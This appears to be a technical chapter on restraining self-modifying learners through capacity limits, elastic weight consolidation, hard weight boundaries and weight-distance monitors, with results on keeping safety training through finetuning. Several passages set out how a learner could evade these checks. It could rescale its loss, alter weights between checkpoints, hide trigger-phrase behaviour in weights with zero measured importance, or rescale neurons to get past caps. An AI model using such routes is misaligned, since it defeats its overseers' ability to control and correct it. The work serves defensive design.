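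The cost to learning depends on how much of the gradient survives. With $g$ the part of the gradient that the learner could use and $\Pi g$ the part left after the removal, Javidnia defines compatibility as

$$\kappa=\frac{\|\Pi g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

If the gradient is $(3,\,4)$ and the second direction is protected, $\kappa$ is $9/25$, or 0.36. Under the procedure's conditions, a full step along the remaining direction achieves at least $\kappa/3$ of the unrestricted update's loss reduction, or 12% in this example.

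A separate correction keeps the outputs on the stored examples exactly the same. Javidnia states that this does not guarantee the same behaviour on other inputs. The correction also takes much more computation than ordinary training, and someone has to choose the examples. But it is closer to what a designer usually wants than a cap on the norm, because it distinguishes between steps of equal length with very different effects.

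### Limiting what the learner can become

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, also by Wang, Dorchen and Jin, puts the limit on the range of models that a learner can turn itself into. A learner's hypothesis class is the set of functions available to it. A common measure of the capacity of a class is its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that it can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that answer "yes" above some point on a line and "no" below it can label any single point either way, but it can't label the lower of two points "yes" and the higher one "no", so its VC dimension is 1.

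Capacity matters because if a class can fit any labels on the training data, a good fit gives no reason to trust its predictions on new data. In the theorem, a class is learnable if, given enough examples from any distribution, a learner can with high probability come as close as required to the best function in the class. By the theorem, this guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if the whole reachable family has bounded capacity. The reachable family is the union of all the classes the learner could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes.

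The paper illustrates this with a learner that labels numbers between $-1$ and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree $d$ crosses zero at most $d$ times, so this class has a VC dimension of $d+1$. The learner may choose its update rule from a short list, and may raise the degree by one whenever doing so increases its utility. Raising the degree enlarges the set of possible polynomials, while changing the update rule only affects how the learner searches that set. With ten training examples at different points, a polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labels, including random ones. If the learner's utility rewards a close fit, each increase up to degree 9 may raise utility while making predictions for new numbers worse. Fixing a maximum degree that suits the amount of data prevents this.

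Wang, Dorchen and Jin turn the theorem into a rule with two gates. A modification must reduce the error on separate validation data by at least a margin $\tau$, and it must keep the learner within a capacity limit $K(m)$, which depends on the number of training examples $m$. If the capacity limit and the amount of validation data ensure that every measured error is within one percentage point of the true error, then any change that passes a margin of three points reduces the true error by at least one point.

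The capacity limit has to cover the whole family of versions the learner can become, taken together. If each version can produce only one function, each has a VC dimension of zero, but if the learner can turn itself into any such version, the family contains every function. Capping the size of the weights may not limit capacity. Dividing all the coefficients of a polynomial by 1,000 leaves its sign the same everywhere, so polynomials with small coefficients can label points in as many ways as those with large ones.

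A network with a fixed number of weights has bounded capacity, but the bound may be too high to be useful. Selfwrite's model has 27 billion weights. If each takes 16 bits to store, the model can have at most $2^{432\text{ billion}}$ forms, so its VC dimension is at most 432 billion. This gives no useful guarantee for a gate with 500 problems. A tighter bound would have to limit the number of edits that the loop could ever accept.

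The guarantees also assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example is drawn separately from the same fixed distribution, and that the validation data are independent of the training data. A system that acts in the world may violate these assumptions because its actions affect what it encounters next. Using validation results to choose later training data can also undermine the guarantees unless the analysis corrects for it.

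Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem protects the learner's generalisation but not its goals. The paper treats the learner's utility as separate from its prediction error. Every polynomial in the example has a counterpart in the same class that gives the opposite label almost everywhere, and both count equally towards capacity. The validation gate would reject the opposite labels on the task it tests but, like Selfwrite's gate, would not detect a change in anything else.

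## Anchoring the weights to an earlier state

A limit on total movement treats every weight alike, although some matter far more than others to what the learner already does well. An anchor can account for these differences if the designer stores a copy of the weights from a time when the system behaved well, estimates how much each weight contributed to that behaviour, and adds a penalty that pulls the important weights back towards their stored values. Weights that seemed unimportant can still change almost freely.

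The method comes from research on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill when it trains on a new one. SEAL showed some forgetting, as its accuracy on earlier passages declined while its edits accumulated. The standard anchoring method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They compare the penalty to springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more.

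### Deriving the penalty

Suppose a network has learned task A from data $D_A$ and must now learn task B from data $D_B$. Training on both sets together would avoid forgetting, but the old data may no longer be available. Kirkpatrick and colleagues treat the weights $\theta$ as unknown quantities, and the data as evidence about which values are probable. Bayes' rule then gives

$$-\log p(\theta\,|\,D_A,D_B)=L_B(\theta)-\log p(\theta\,|\,D_A)+\text{constant}$$

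Here $L_B$ is the loss on the new task, and $p(\theta\,|\,D_A)$ is the posterior for the old task, meaning the probability of each setting of the weights given the old data. The old data enter only through this posterior, so a good approximation to it can replace the data.

Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, spells out the approximation. Training on task A ended at weights $\theta^*$, where $-\log p(\theta\,|\,D_A)$ has a minimum and therefore no slope. Close to a minimum, a smooth function looks like a bowl whose shape depends on its second derivatives, collected in a matrix $H$:

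$$-\log p(\theta\,|\,D_A)\approx\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}H\,(\theta-\theta^*)+\text{constant}$$

This amounts to replacing the posterior with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the anchor $\theta^*$. The matrix $H$ has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes $10^{12}$ entries for a network with a million weights. EWC approximates $H$ by the number of old examples times a quantity called the Fisher information, and keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry $F_i$ for each weight. It then replaces the number of examples with an adjustable strength $\lambda$. The network trains on

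$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

The Fisher information of a weight measures how sharply the network's output probabilities respond when that weight changes. A common way to estimate it is to compute how fast the log probability of the correct answer changes with the weight on each old example, square each result so that increases and decreases don't cancel out, and average the squares. The estimate needs only ordinary gradients, and it is never negative, so a penalty scaled by it never pushes a weight away from its anchor.

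To illustrate $F$, let a network's single weight $\theta$ be the log odds it gives to the correct one of two answers. If the correct answer has a probability of 50%, raising $\theta$ by 0.1 increases that probability to 52.5%, and $F$ is 0.25. If the probability is 99%, the same change adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, and $F$ is only 0.0001.

EWC can work only if some good solution for task B lies near the anchor. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect this in large networks because many different settings of the weights perform equally well. They tested EWC on images of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way for each task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved much of the first skill but left too little freedom to learn the second, whereas EWC let the network learn both. They also trained an agent on ten video games in turn, scored so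 that reaching human level on all ten would total 10. The total stayed below 1 without EWC. With EWC, the agent learned several games but fell short of ten separately trained networks. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting but slightly impaired learning of new tasks.

### Setting up an anchor

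The designer first chooses the anchor weights and the reference data, which are examples of the behaviour worth keeping. The choice of data matters as much as the choice of weights. In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot navigation model to give people more room than objects, and then to slow down or stop before likely collisions. They used EWC to protect earlier behaviour during the second stage. When they estimated importance on video frames with no danger ahead, behaviour on such frames degraded by 3.6%, compared with 25% without EWC. The model's accuracy at distinguishing people from objects was 74% without EWC, and reached 93% only after they also estimated importance on matched scenes in which an object had replaced the person.

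Next, the designer computes $F$ once, at the anchor, and stores it. The designer then sets $\lambda$, usually by trying several values, because the derivation gives no value that suits every task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues settled on 400 for the video games. Finally, someone has to test the trained network on fresh examples of the old behaviour, because a low penalty means only that the weights that seemed important have stayed near their anchors.

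### Who sets the strength of the pull

If a weight with importance $F=4$ is a distance $d$ from its anchor and $\lambda=10$, the penalty pulls it back with a gradient of $\lambda F d=40d$. If the new task pushes it away with a constant gradient of 1, the two gradients balance at $d=1/40=0.025$. Multiplying the task loss by 100 moves the balance point to $d=2.5$, even though the anchor, the importance and $\lambda$ stay the same.

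In practice, the task gradient shrinks as the learner gets better at the task, but an anchor's effective strength still depends on the size of that gradient. A learner that sets the scale of its own loss therefore also sets the effective strength of its anchor. A learner that chooses its training data has a similar influence, because examples that the network gets badly wrong produce larger gradients.

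The learning rate $\eta$ determines whether the penalty pulls the weight toward the anchor or pushes it away. With plain gradient descent, each step on the penalty alone multiplies the distance from the anchor, $d$, by $1-\eta\lambda F$. At a learning rate of 0.01, the distance shrinks by 40% per step. At 0.1, each step overshoots the anchor and leaves the weight three times as far away on the other side. For this weight, the penalty increases the distance at any rate above 0.05.

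*Empirical investigations on WVA structural issues* (2022) reports such blow-ups in networks where some importances become extremely large, and proposes dividing each importance by $1+\eta\lambda F_i$ so that the pull never exceeds the distance to the anchor. In the example, a rate of 0.1 now shrinks the distance by 80% per step. But the correction weakens the spring as the rate rises. Against the same constant push of 1, the weight settles at $0.025+\eta$, so if the learner raises its rate to 1, the weight settles at 1.025 instead of 0.025.

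SEAL's model chooses its own training data, and in the puzzle version it also chooses the learning rate. A learner with its own update rule, such as Irie's matrix or the model in Selfwrite, has more freedom because its updates need not follow the penalty's gradient.

### Where the estimates of importance go wrong

Even when the learner follows the combined loss exactly, the penalty can misjudge which changes do harm.

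Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their estimates by adding random noise to the weights of a network that could play one game. Noise concentrated on the weights with low importance in $F$ did less damage than equal noise on all the weights, so the estimates are informative. They then confined the noise to directions that, based on $F$, should not have affected the output, but it did about as much damage as the noise concentrated on unimportant weights. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

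One cause is that the quadratic penalty matches the old loss only near the anchor. In the single-weight network that is 99% sure of the right answer, $\theta$ is about 4.6 and $F$ is 0.0001. Moving $\theta$ back to 0 reduces the network to guessing, but with $\lambda=10$ the penalty is only about 0.011. The real loss on the old example rises by 0.68, which is 6.8 when multiplied by the same $\lambda$, or roughly 650 times the penalty.

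This example also shows the problem of vanishing gradients. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, point out that a classifier's gradient for each answer is the predicted probability minus the correct one. A confident, correct network therefore has almost no gradient, so EWC assigns little importance to the weights behind its best-learned behaviour. This happens often because designers estimate importance after training. To fix this, Liu and Chang flip the sign of the network's raw scores while computing importance, which makes a confident right answer look like a confident mistake. In the example, this raises $F$ from 0.0001 to 0.98.

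Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traces the fault to a more general cause. EWC weights each reference example by the squared size of its output gradient, so examples the network gets wrong count most. In a small test, Wiest mislabelled 5% of the training examples, and these accounted for 78% of the total importance, so the anchor mostly protected mistakes. Dividing each example's contribution by its squared output gradient, plus a small constant to prevent division by zero, cut the mislabelled examples' share to 5.4%. This change raised average accuracy on a held-out image classification test by 2.00 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07) but made no clear difference on language tasks. Wiest also tried Liu and Chang's remedy, which did better than ordinary EWC at labelling regions of images but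 worse on the image classification benchmark.

Keeping only the diagonal of $H$ causes a separate error, because it ignores how weights act together. Suppose the output depends on the sum of two weights, each with $F=1$. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, while raising both by 1 changes the sum by 2. The diagonal penalty is $\lambda$ in both cases, but the full $H$ would give 0 and $2\lambda$. If 100 weights feed the same sum and all move together, the diagonal penalty is only a hundredth of the full one. Moving such weights together can therefore change a learner's behaviour with little penalty.

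### Anchors that move

Designers of a system that keeps learning have a reason to update the anchor. After the network learns task B, that skill also needs protection, and a penalty that pulls the weights toward their values before task B would work against it.

Huszár shows that the Bayesian derivation gives a single penalty, centred on the most recent weights, with the importances from all earlier tasks added together. Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead add a separate penalty for each task, centred on the weights at the end of that task, which counts the early tasks more than once. Suppose the best value of a weight is 0 for task A and 1 for task B, and the weight is equally important for both. Training on B with a penalty centred on 0 leaves the weight at 0.5, which is the right compromise. During training on a third task, penalties centred on 0 and 0.5 pull the weight towards 0.25, closer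 to task A.

This lasting bias towards the first task is a flaw for someone who cares equally about every task, but a designer whose first task is safety training may want it, because an anchor that follows the learner can drift. Suppose that every round of training applies the same push of 1 to the weight from the worked example, and that the designer then moves the anchor to wherever the weight has settled. If the stiffness stays at 40, the weight moves 0.025 per round and is 2.5 from its original value after 100 rounds. Adding up the importances, as Huszár recommends, reduces this drift to about 0.13 after 100 rounds, though it never stops growing. A fixed anchor would keep the weight 0.025 from its original value throughout.

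Liu and Chang describe a variant, online EWC, that gradually discounts old importances. If it keeps 90% of the accumulated importance each round, the stiffness in this example levels off at ten times its original value, and the weight keeps drifting by about 0.0025 per round. Each step looks small when measured from the latest anchor, so an observer has to keep the original weights to notice the drift.

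### Preserving safety training through finetuning

A language model can stop refusing dangerous requests after it is finetuned for another purpose, even on harmless data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated this as catastrophic forgetting and compared several ways to prevent it. They imagined a company that finetunes its model on data uploaded by customers, so it controls the training procedure but not the data.

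The researchers first trained LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals. They then finetuned it on mathematics, on judging the sentiment of film reviews, or on programming. The new data were either all benign or included 10% harmful requests with harmful answers.

Besides EWC, the comparison covered several other anchors. Replay mixes stored examples of old behaviour into the new training. Distillation trains the model to match the outputs or internal activity of its earlier self. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) applies distillation to the customer's data, matching activity in the last hidden layer. Dark Experience Replay (DER) combines replay with distillation by storing harmful prompts with the raw scores that the safety-trained model gave to each possible next token. It then penalises the squared difference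 between those scores and the current ones. A-GEM also stores safety examples, but uses them to compute the gradient of the safety loss. If a training step would raise that loss, A-GEM removes the part of the step's gradient that would do so. Refresh Learning replays safety examples and adds a brief unlearning step before each training step. After training, MagMax merges the safety and new-task weight changes by keeping the larger of the two for each weight.

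The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that the finetuned model answered unsafely according to an automatic judge.

| Method | Benign data: maths / sentiment / code | Mixed data: maths / sentiment / code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 66.0 / 6.2 / 46.4 | 76.7 / 78.3 / 86.9 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 1.6 / 8.7 | Not tested |
| LwF | 2.7 / 2.1 / 4.3 | 2.7 / 2.1 / 4.3 |
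| A-GEM | 0.9 / 1.6 / 0.4 | 16.6 / 15.0 / 6.8 |
| DER | 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.5 | 2.3 / 5.9 / 1.7 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.0 | Not tested |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 2.2 / 9.3 | Not tested |

EWC did worst of the six on mathematics, where the model still answered 44.8% of harmful requests. On programming it prevented most of the forgetting, but the model solved only 8.5% of the problems, compared with 20.7% after ordinary finetuning. EWC therefore constrained the weights too little on mathematics and too much on programming, which fits the worked example, where the effect of a given $\lambda$ depended on how strongly the new task pushed the weights.

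Alssum and colleagues judge DER the most reliable method, although it did not have the lowest attack rate in every column. Refresh Learning did slightly better on benign data but lost 8.1 points of accuracy on sentiment, while DER lost at most 2.8 points on any task with benign data. On mathematics, DER's attack rate rose only to 4.8% when 30% of the data was harmful, while LwF's jumped to 55.6% at 20%. LwF's attack rates for benign data and for 10% harmful data are identical in every column, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, so its apparent robustness at 10% deserves little trust.

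The formulas suggest that stored outputs worked so well because DER uses them to measure behaviour directly, at the current weights, on prompts chosen to test it. The stored scores also cover every possible next token, so they contain more information than the refusal alone. EWC uses the gradients at the anchor to predict which weight changes will alter behaviour, and the prediction gets worse as the weights move. LwF compares behaviour too, but on whatever data the customer uploads, which may hardly involve refusals. A-GEM removes only the part of a step that directly opposes its current estimate of the safety gradient, and it doesn't restore behaviour that has already drifted. When the new data contradict the old behaviour, DER's penalty keeps growing as the model's outputs move further from the stored ones.

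DER preserved the model's tendency to refuse better than its ability to judge when to refuse. After finetuning on mixed data, the model trained with DER refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 3.0% or less for LwF. DER's memory contained only harmful prompts and refusals, so it didn't penalise the model for refusing harmless requests.

DER needed only 250 stored examples for mathematics and sentiment, and it also outperformed LwF on two other models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. But the company in this scenario writes the loss function and runs the training. DER's anchor is as soft as EWC's, and a learner could weaken it in the same way if it could rescale its own loss or edit the stored scores.

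### What to anchor, and against what

Estimating importance for every weight becomes expensive in large models, and the full Fisher matrix is out of reach. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore anchors directions that are cheaper to find. A singular value decomposition describes a matrix as a list of input directions, each linked to an output direction with a certain strength. The method stores the 768 strongest input and output directions of each original matrix $W^0$, as the columns of $V$ and $U$, and penalises changes to how the matrix links them:

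$$\lambda\,\big\|U^{\top}(W-W^0)\,V\big\|_F^2$$

These dominant directions overlap only partly with the sensitive ones. In the first attention layer of three models, a block covering 5% of the possible changes accounted for about 20% of the squared gradients. That is four times the share expected by chance, but 80% of the sensitivity lies outside the block. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the penalty applies to only 3.5% of the dimensions along which the matrix can change.

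The gains were correspondingly modest. After Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, its average score on six other benchmarks fell from 54.1 to 52.7 with ordinary finetuning and to 53.4 with the anchor, while its mathematics score was 1.4 points higher with the anchor. The anchor barely helped on the safety benchmark, where the score fell from 73.0 to 70.3 with ordinary finetuning and to 70.5 with the anchor. It helped more on Llama-3.1-8B, where the safety score was 2.7 points higher than with ordinary finetuning. The method used 6% more computing time and about 60% more peak memory. Protecting too many directions held back learning, as anchoring all weights equally strongly did in the original EWC experiments.

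Models that forget their safety training may also tend to move back towards their pretrained state. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier evidence that finetuned language models tend to revert towards their behaviour before safety training, because the original training data vastly outweigh the safety data. Bach and colleagues finetuned two models on 3,000 harmless examples, selected by the size of the gradient each produced. On Qwen-2.5-7B, examples with the largest gradients raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 18.4%, while examples with moderate gradients raised it to only 5.8%. The large-gradient examples also left the model closer to its pretrained version, with a KL divergence of 0.14 instead of 0.18, and further from the safety-trained version, at 0.25 instead of 0.17. Llama showed the same pattern.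 The gradients of these examples correlated only modestly with the direction back towards the pretrained weights, and only in the last layer.

If this reversion is real, anchoring to the pretrained weights would help undo safety training, so a designer should anchor to the weights produced by that training instead. A learner that picks its own data could also overcome a soft anchor without aiming to, by choosing the examples it can learn the most from.

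Bach and colleagues also describe the safe weights around an aligned model as a basin with sharp edges, beyond which safety collapses. A quadratic penalty matches such an edge poorly because it is barely larger just outside the basin than just inside.

### Turning the pull into a boundary

To harden an anchor, the designer replaces the penalty with an allowed region and gives a separate process the job of keeping the weights inside it. The process stores the anchor and the importances where the learner cannot write to them. After every update, it computes the weighted distance

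$$S=\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

If $S$ exceeds a limit $r^2$, the process moves the weights back along a straight line towards the anchor until they reach the edge of the region:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta^*+\frac{r}{\sqrt S}\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

With $r=0.1$, the weight from the worked example can never end a step more than 0.05 from its anchor. Multiplying the task loss by 100, raising the learning rate or replacing the update rule doesn't change this limit. The process checks only the updated weights, so it works equally well for gradient descent, a program such as Selfwrite's, or a matrix that rewrites itself. It has to run before the new weights take effect, which for Irie's matrix means after every input.

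The boundary limits learning whenever the new task requires an important weight to move. Suppose the task loss is $\tfrac12(d-0.4)^2$, which is lowest when the weight moves by 0.4. If $F=4$, the weight stops at 0.05, and the learner removes only 23% of the loss. If $F=0.04$, the weight may move by up to 0.5, and the learner can remove all of it. A large update to one weight can also limit learning in another. If both weights share one budget and an update puts them at 0.5 and 0.4, the process scales them back to about 0.05 and 0.04, and the less important weight loses nine tenths of its progress. Finding the nearest allowed point would preserve more of that progress but takes more computation.

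The anchor and the importances require a moderate amount of storage. For a model the size of Selfwrite's, with 27 billion 16-bit weights, each takes 54 gigabytes.

Every error in $F$ affects a boundary in weight space, and the alternative is to put the boundary around behaviour. Wiest starts from this form, in which training minimises the new loss while keeping a chosen quantity, such as the network's outputs on old examples, within an allowed set. He then replaces the constraint with a penalty, because checking old data at every step takes too much computation and continual learning normally rules out keeping the data. A designer who wants a predictable system may be able to keep a few hundred reference prompts, as DER does. An outside process can run the updated model on them and restore the last accepted weights if the outputs differ too much from the stored ones. Bach and colleagues list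 three obstacles to training inside a safety basin: measuring it takes a lot of computation, the measure has no usable gradient, and it cannot be used to identify which training examples cause the drift. A process that only accepts or rejects updates still has to do the measurement, but it needs neither a gradient nor the cause of the drift.

Both kinds of boundary preserve only the behaviour tested by the reference data. Wiest acknowledges that the method derives a penalty once someone has chosen what to preserve, but cannot determine whether that choice is sufficient. Suppose some weights affect the output only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and no reference prompt contains it. Their gradients are zero on all the reference data, so $F$ is zero for these weights, and they can move any distance without adding to $S$. The test on stored outputs would not detect the change either.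 A learner could use those weights to develop a second set of behaviours that appears only with that phrase, and remain at the exact centre of the allowed region. Adding a small constant to every $F_i$ would limit how far these weights can move, but it would also restrict the weights that most need to be free to change for new tasks.

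## Measuring how far the weights and the behaviour have moved

Anchors and update caps both restrict what a learner may become. A designer who isn't sure where the limits should lie may instead let the learner move freely and measure how far it goes. Weight distance is the usual measure because it takes little compute, needs no test questions and works for any update rule. But it is easy to misread, because two learners can reach nearly the same behaviour at very different distances from their starting weights.

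### Setting up the monitor

The monitor is a program that runs outside the learner and keeps a copy of the starting weights $\theta_0$ where the learner cannot write to it. At each checkpoint, when the training program saves the current weights $\theta_t$, the monitor computes the weight distance $D_t$ and the path length $P_t$:

$$D_t=\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|,\qquad P_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\|\theta_s-\theta_{s-1}\|$$

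A path much longer than the distance means that many of the learner's changes have cancelled out.

A threshold has no natural value, so the designer has to set it using runs that turned out well. Suppose 19 benign runs have finished and the designer sets the threshold at the largest distance any of them reached. If the next run is also benign and comes from the same process, its distance is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20. A self-modifying learner can break the assumption that the process stays the same.

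The designer also has to decide what an alarm triggers. It might add a line to a log, pause the run until someone has tested the model, or restore the last accepted weights. A monitor constrains the learner only if an alarm stops or reverses the run, and even automatic restoration enforces the limit only at checkpoints. A learner that writes its own weights could change them after one checkpoint, act, and change them back before the next without affecting either measurement.

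### Two runs with equal scores

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) provide a good test of weight distance in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4 billion weights, using two methods that both learn from a score.

At each step, evolution strategies (ES) make 30 copies of the model, add different random noise to every weight of each copy, and score the copies on the task. They then move the model's weights towards the noise in the copies that did well and away from the noise in the others, without using gradients. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes eight answers to each problem, and a gradient step makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

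Hoy and colleagues first trained the model on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The model solved 20.5% of the test puzzles before training, 75.1% after 100 steps of ES and 74.5% after GRPO. They then continued training on school mathematics, chemistry questions and reading comprehension, and tracked scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and IFEval, neither of which was part of the training.

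| | Start | ES, one task | GRPO, one task | ES, four tasks | GRPO, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | 0 | 87.28 | 1.00 | 173.00 | 1.84 |
| MMLU (%) | 77.5 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 | 78.3 |
| IFEval (%) | 79.7 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

After one task, the two models were about equally good at Countdown and had each lost half a point on MMLU, but the ES model's weights had moved 87 times as far as the GRPO model's. A threshold of 10 would flag the ES run and pass the GRPO run, although their scores at that stage don't justify treating them differently.

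### Why evolution strategies move so far

Most of the distance comes from noise. Let $\epsilon_i$ be the noise vector for copy $i$, with one standard normal entry for each of the $d$ weights, and let $N$ be the number of copies. The method standardises the copies' scores to values $Z_i$ with a mean of zero and a variance of one, and then updates the weights with a step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

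Consider weights that make no difference to the task. Their noise is unrelated to the scores, so each weight's change is a sum of $N$ random terms with variances $\alpha^2Z_i^2/N^2$. The values $Z_i^2$ add up to $N$, which gives the change a variance of $\alpha^2/N$. Adding this over all $d$ weights gives an expected squared step length of $\alpha^2d/N$. Successive steps point in unrelated directions, so on average their squared lengths add, as the squared sides of a right-angled triangle do. After $T$ steps,

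$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2=\frac{\alpha^2\,d\,T}{N}$$

This is the law of a random walk, in which distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. With Hoy and colleagues' settings of $\alpha=0.00075$, $d=4.02$ billion, $T=100$ and $N=30$, the predicted distance after the first task is 86.8, and they measured 87.28. For the second, third and fourth tasks, the law predicts 122.8, 150.4 and 173.7, and they measured 122.76, 149.99 and 173.00. These predictions use no information about the tasks. In longer runs, the squared distance grew 3.6% more slowly than predicted for Qwen and 2.4% faster for a Llama model with 3 billion weights.

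Little of the weights' movement is useful. According to Hoy and colleagues' analysis of a single step, when the score rises steadily in one direction, the average update along that direction is at most $\alpha$ long. A hundred such updates add up to no more than 0.075, while the noise moves the weights 87 units away. The noise does little harm at first because most directions barely affect the task. Hoy and colleagues found that weighted averages of the final ES and GRPO weights did about as well as the two models themselves.

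Distance can therefore hide a change as well as exaggerate one. The model learned Countdown through GRPO training with a weight change of length 1.00. Adding a change of that size at a right angle to the ES noise would raise the distance from 87.28 to $\sqrt{87.28^2+1^2}$, or about 87.29. A threshold that allows for benign ES runs could not detect so small an increase.

Under this law, a threshold for ES has to rise with the number of steps. Benign runs of 100 steps would suggest a limit a little above 87, but an equally benign run of 400 steps would reach about twice that. At these settings, an ES run would pass a fixed threshold of 10 on its second step. Under GRPO the distance levelled off after about 50 steps, so a threshold for that method should follow a different curve.

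The two methods also differ in path length. Each ES step is about 8.7 long, so the path after 100 steps is about 870, ten times the distance. If the monitor measured only at the end of each task, it would compute a path of about 350 after four tasks, when the true path was about 3,500. Path lengths are therefore comparable only between runs with the same checkpoint spacing. Gradient methods also differ from one another. *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) compared GRPO with supervised finetuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. In three models, 81% to 93% of the gradient accumulated over successive steps under supervised finetuning, but only 18% to 28% did under GRPO, because its steps pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

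These differences suggest that distance could be used to detect a change in the learning rule, even if it doesn't show what the learner is learning. An observer who knows which update rule a learner is supposed to follow can predict how its distance should grow. If a learner using ES doubled its step size, its squared distance would grow four times as fast, a change far larger than the 4% errors that Hoy and colleagues found. A learner that knew about the check could evade it by keeping the size of its steps the same and changing only their direction.

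### What the distance did predict

The larger distance eventually did harm. With ES, accuracy on MMLU fell after every task, from 77.0% to 76.2%, 74.6% and 73.8%, while with GRPO it ended slightly above where it started. Across three ES runs, average accuracy also fell on Countdown, an earlier task, from 74.5% just after training to 64.9% after the fourth task, although the runs varied a great deal. With GRPO, it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run on the Llama model, accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO.

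Hoy and colleagues suggest that a trained model sits on a broad plateau, where it can move randomly up to some radius before it begins to lose general abilities. Moving the model along the ES direction damaged the two outside tests about as much as moving it in a random direction. Moving it along the GRPO direction did more damage per unit of distance, which fits the idea that GRPO concentrates its changes where they have the most effect. If this is right, no single distance threshold would suit both kinds of movement, since a distance of 100 could be safe in a random direction but severely damaging in a chosen one.

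The evidence that distance itself caused the forgetting is weaker. Distance and the number of tasks increased together in these runs, so the later tasks could account for some of the decline. The pattern was also reversed on IFEval, where ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3 points, at a distance of only 1.84.

### Moving the weights without changing the function

A learner's weights can also move a long way without changing the function it computes. Many networks use an activation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) uses this property to show that multiplying one layer's weights by $c$ and dividing the next layer's by $c$ leaves the network's output the same for every input.

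A network with one hidden unit, an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3 returns $6x$ for a positive input $x$. Multiplying the input weight by $c=10$ and dividing the output weight by $c$ changes the weights to 20 and 0.3, but the network still returns $6x$. The weight distance is $\sqrt{18^2+2.7^2}\approx18.2$, which exceeds a threshold of 10 although the behaviour is identical.

Rescaling also changes how much damage an absolute cap allows. Suppose that each edit may change the output weight by at most 0.3. In the original network, the largest reduction takes this weight from 3 to 2.7 and lowers the output by 10%. In the rescaled network, it takes the weight from 0.3 to 0 and removes the output altogether. A relative cap of 10% per layer allows a reduction from 3 to 2.7 in one case and from 0.3 to 0.27 in the other, which is a 10% loss of output in both. Rescaling multiplies a layer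 $W$ and any equivalent edit $\Delta W$ by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio:

$$\frac{\|c\,\Delta W\|}{\|c\,W\|}=\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}$$

A relative cap therefore has the same effect on an edit before and after the rescaling. But the rescaling also moves the weights, so a monitor of total distance will register it. To exclude it, the monitor can divide each layer by its norm before comparing it with the starting layer, and track the product of the norms separately. In a ReLU network without biases, the divided layers and that product completely determine the function.

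Even this doesn't deal with rescaling inside a layer. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) describes the same operation for a single neuron, whose incoming weights grow while its outgoing weights shrink. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with one incoming weight of 1. The layer's norm is 1.41, and a 10% cap allows a change of 0.14. If the learner multiplies the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and divides its outgoing weight by 10, the layer's norm rises to 10.05. The cap now allows a change of 1.005, enough to delete the second neuron's incoming weight in one edit. The learner could do the rescaling in 23 edits that each obey the cap and leave every output unchanged. Applying the cap to each neuron separately would prevent the deletion.

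Language models such as Qwen don't use ReLU, but their weights can be rescaled in a similar way. Their feedforward blocks multiply two projections of the input together and pass the product to a third matrix, so a learner can multiply one of the projections by $c$ and divide the third matrix by $c$ without changing the output. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) cautions that a measure unaffected by rescaling may still be affected by other changes that preserve the function, such as swapping two hidden neurons together with all their connections.

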